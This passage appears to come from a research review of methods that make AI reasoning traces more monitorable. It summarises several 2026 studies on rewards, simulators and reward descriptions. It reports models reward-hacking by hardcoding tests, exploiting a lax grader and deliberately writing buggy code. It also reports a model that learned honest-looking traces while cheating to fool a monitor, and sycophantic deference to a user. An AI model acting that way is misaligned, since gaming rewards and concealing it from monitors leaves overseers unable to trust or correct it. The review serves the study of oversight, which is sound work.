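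Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, leave the question in place and add a reward for traces that carry information about the output. The measure is the mutual information between trace and output, given the prompt. The researchers estimate it from the group of outputs that GRPO samples for each prompt:

Information reward = log p(output | own trace, prompt) − log of the average of p(output | trace, prompt) over all traces in the group

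Suppose a group has four traces, one leading to 39 and three leading to 36. The model gives 39 a probability of 0.9 after the first trace and 0.1 after each of the others, so the average is 0.3. The reward for answering 39 after the first trace is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. If the model copies the professor's answer regardless of its own reasoning, the probability is 0.9 after all four traces, so the average is also 0.9 and the reward is zero.

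The calculation in effect swaps traces while keeping the prompt fixed, so this reward directly encourages the model to answer through its trace. However, it gives little credit on questions that the model always answers the same way. If all four traces correctly reach 36, the model gives 36 a high probability after each, and the reward is again zero even if every answer came from its trace.

Anwar and colleagues also prove that a trace can help a monitor only if it carries information about the output, but that such information isn't enough. The total splits into two parts:

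Information about the output = information about the property being monitored + information about everything else in the output

A trace might determine the variable names in a program but reveal nothing about whether the program cheats. Compared with reading the prompt alone, reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × the information the trace adds about the property being monitored). With 0.02 units of information, for example, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

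The researchers tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two tasks with loopholes. In one, the model wrote short Python programs and could earn the task reward by hardcoding the answers to two visible tests. In the other, a grader of hard mathematics problems accepted any negative number. A monitor read the prompt and trace, and the model earned an extra reward when the monitor judged that the model wasn't cheating.

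That extra reward backfired when used alone. The model learned to write honest-looking traces while cheating in about 75% of its programs and nearly all its mathematics answers. In one problem about melting snowballs, the model reasoned in its trace that half of the smaller snowball was left, but answered −50. When the researchers added the information reward, the model stopped cheating on the programs and never learned to cheat on the mathematics. On the snowball problem it answered ½, which was also wrong but matched its trace.

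The information reward doesn't penalise cheating. It seems to have worked by tying the trace to the output, which let the monitor detect cheating and withhold its own reward. This may explain why the hacks disappeared here but persisted in Jia and colleagues' experiments, where no monitor affected the reward.

An alternative reward gave +1 when the monitor's verdict was correct and −1 when it was wrong. It worked about as well, but it needs a reliable label for every output, and a developer with such labels could often penalise the cheating directly. It also rewards disclosure to a particular monitor, whereas the information reward applies to the whole output. Anwar and colleagues say neither method removes cheating or concealment entirely.

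### Predicting the answer to a different question

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it helps another model predict what the first model would do on a changed question. If a prompt includes a professor's opinion, the changed question is the same one without it. Training repeats the following steps for up to six rounds:

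1. The model answers both versions of each question.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first version with its trace and answer, and predicts the answer to the other version. A correct prediction counts the trace as faithful.
3. The model rewrites its unfaithful traces to state the opinion's influence, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction from the simulator.
4. An update makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

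The loss in the last step has one part for each kind of trace:

Loss = −w × log p(faithful trace and answer) − 0.4 × w × log(1 − p(unfaithful trace and answer))

The weight w depends on whether the trace helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

One question put to gpt-oss-120b asked whether eating a husband's last donut was morally unacceptable, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's view in its reasoning. After training, it argued that most people would say yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

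Before training, the monitor detected 12% of the cases where a cue changed gpt-oss-120b's answer to a question about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The gains extended to kinds of cue that the model hadn't seen in training, and were much larger than the gains from simply asking for faithful reasoning. Rewriting also beat ordinary RL on the same measure. It reached a score in two hours that RL took more than ten hours to reach, and RL made the traces about a third longer.

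Two results suggest that the models learned something fairly narrow. Qwen3-235B-A22B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. When the changed question was a related one with no cue, prediction accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more predictable answers, not better traces.

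This method trains models to disclose a cue's influence, and Hase and Potts say that a trained model may defer to professors as much as before. Its answer could depend on the new admission, since the model now often argues for one option and then announces that it will choose the other. But the simulator tests only whether the trace predicts the answer to the changed question, and with two options per question, knowing that the cue decided the answer is enough to predict it. The models ranged from 4 to 235 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest and largest both began at 35% and ended at 61% and 70%, so the method at least doesn't weaken with size.

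### Rewarding admissions

Fu and colleagues used a wider range of influences, including extra evidence, suggested answers, pressure to fail on purpose and incentives to deceive. They compared three ways to train a model to describe these influences.

In the first, a frozen copy of the model receives private guidance to explain how it used or rejected the influence. The student then learns to imitate the copy's outputs without seeing the guidance. In the second, the student writes its own outputs, and the frozen copy scores each token of the trace with and without the guidance. The student learns to match a mixture of the two sets of probabilities:

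Target = (1 − α) × probability without guidance + α × probability with guidance

This version leaves the answer tokens out of the loss, so it trains the answer only indirectly.

The third method is RL with a reward based on two separate calls to a judge model. In one call, the judge sees only the answer and checks whether it matches the behaviour that the influence encourages. In the other, the judge sees only the trace and checks whether the trace commits to that behaviour and cites the influence as a reason.

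| | Trace cites the influence and commits | Trace doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shows the behaviour | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't | −2 | 0 |

The penalties discourage a trace that says one thing before an answer that does another. But the reward also favours giving in to the influence. If a model that follows it admits this with probability d, the expected reward is:

4d − 2(1 − d) = 6d − 2

This is positive when d is above one third, while a model that ignores the influence gets zero reward. A model could therefore learn to fail on purpose or deceive more often, as long as its output discloses this. The reward may be acceptable in an experiment on monitoring, but it would be a poor choice for a model in general use.

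Fu and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion. They tested each model with all three methods and three monitors, for 27 combinations. The average score based on the upper bound for causal recall rose in all 27, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26. RL raised Mistral's upper-bound score from 45.76 to 76.28 with one monitor, while one Qwen3.5-9B score rose by only 0.01.

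The averages hide cases where the two bounds move in opposite directions. The token-scoring method, for example, raised Qwen3.5-4B's upper-bound score on logic questions by 12.45 points but lowered its lower-bound score by 6.22. This can happen even if the monitor flags the same share of hinted answers before and after training. Suppose that share stays at 60%, but the share that the hint must have caused falls from 80% to 65%. The upper bound then rises from 0.75 to 0.92, and the lower bound falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

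All three methods train what the model discloses in its trace, and Fu and colleagues state that higher scores don't establish greater faithfulness. The RL reward goes slightly further because it penalises mismatches between trace and answer, but agreement between the two doesn't show that one produced the other.

### Telling the model what the reward pays for

Most of these disclosure methods need examples of the influence that the trace should mention, but developers often don't know in advance what a flawed reward will teach. Yan and Hewitt therefore proposed reward description training, which infers the flaw from an earlier training run.

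The researchers first train a model with the flawed reward and save its outputs for 50 held-out prompts every ten steps. They select the five prompts whose outputs varied most in reward. A language model, gpt-5.6-terra, compares the high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and writes eight candidate descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the candidate that most increases an untrained model's reward when they add it to the prompt. For the judging task, one such description was that the reward favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality.

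Training then restarts from the untrained model. For each prompt, half of the outputs are generated with the description included and half from the original prompt. The update reinforces high-scoring outputs as responses to the original prompt, so the model learns to bring up the reward without being told about it. Both halves are necessary because, when every prompt included the description, nearly every trace mentioned it, and the rewards did not favor traces that did.

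The table shows the results for models trained on the flawed rewards. Intervention g-mean² measures whether the monitor detects hacks. Reward-intent g-mean² measures whether the monitor can identify which reward a model was trained on. It is the share of outputs the monitor flags from the model trained on the flawed reward, multiplied by the share it leaves unflagged from the model trained on the true reward.

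| Task | Model | Hack rate after | Intervention g-mean² | Reward-intent g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 0.31 → 0.91 | 0.30 → 0.85 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 45% | 0.23 → 0.17 | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano | 88% | 0.08 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.84 |
| Judging | gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 0.01 → 0.36 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 0.04 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.44 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano | 100% | 0.02 → 0.25 | 0.02 → 0.15 |
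| Coding | gpt-oss-20b | 55% | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.26 → 0.85 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 59% | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.63 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano | 66% | 0.00 → 0.15 | 0.01 → 0.97 |
| Average | | 79% | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The two scores rose by an average of 24 and 42 points on a 100-point scale. The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from gpt-oss-120b on the length task, the only case where neither score improved.

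The two scores differ most on coding, where a program counts as a hack only if it passes some tests and fails others. If a model writes out a plan to produce a faulty program and the program then fails every test, the first score counts the monitor's warning as a false alarm, while the second counts it as a success.

Other false alarms were actual mistakes by the monitor. Under the description of the true reward for the judging task, scores should be as close to a tie as possible, regardless of response quality. Models trained on the true reward repeated this in their traces, and the monitor flagged them even though they were doing what the developers wanted.

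Yan and Hewitt again gave the traces to the original, untrained models to see whether the traces alone would produce the hack. On coding, the hack rate was 28 percentage points higher with traces from description training than with traces from ordinary training. The description-training traces contained explicit plans such as "We need to produce buggy solution". These traces held more of what determined the output, although the trained model might still have hacked without them.

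On the length task, the old and new traces led the untrained models to hack about equally often, but only the new ones contained an explicit statement that the response should exceed the word limit. Description training made the hack on this task easier for a monitor to recognise without making the traces more effective at producing it.
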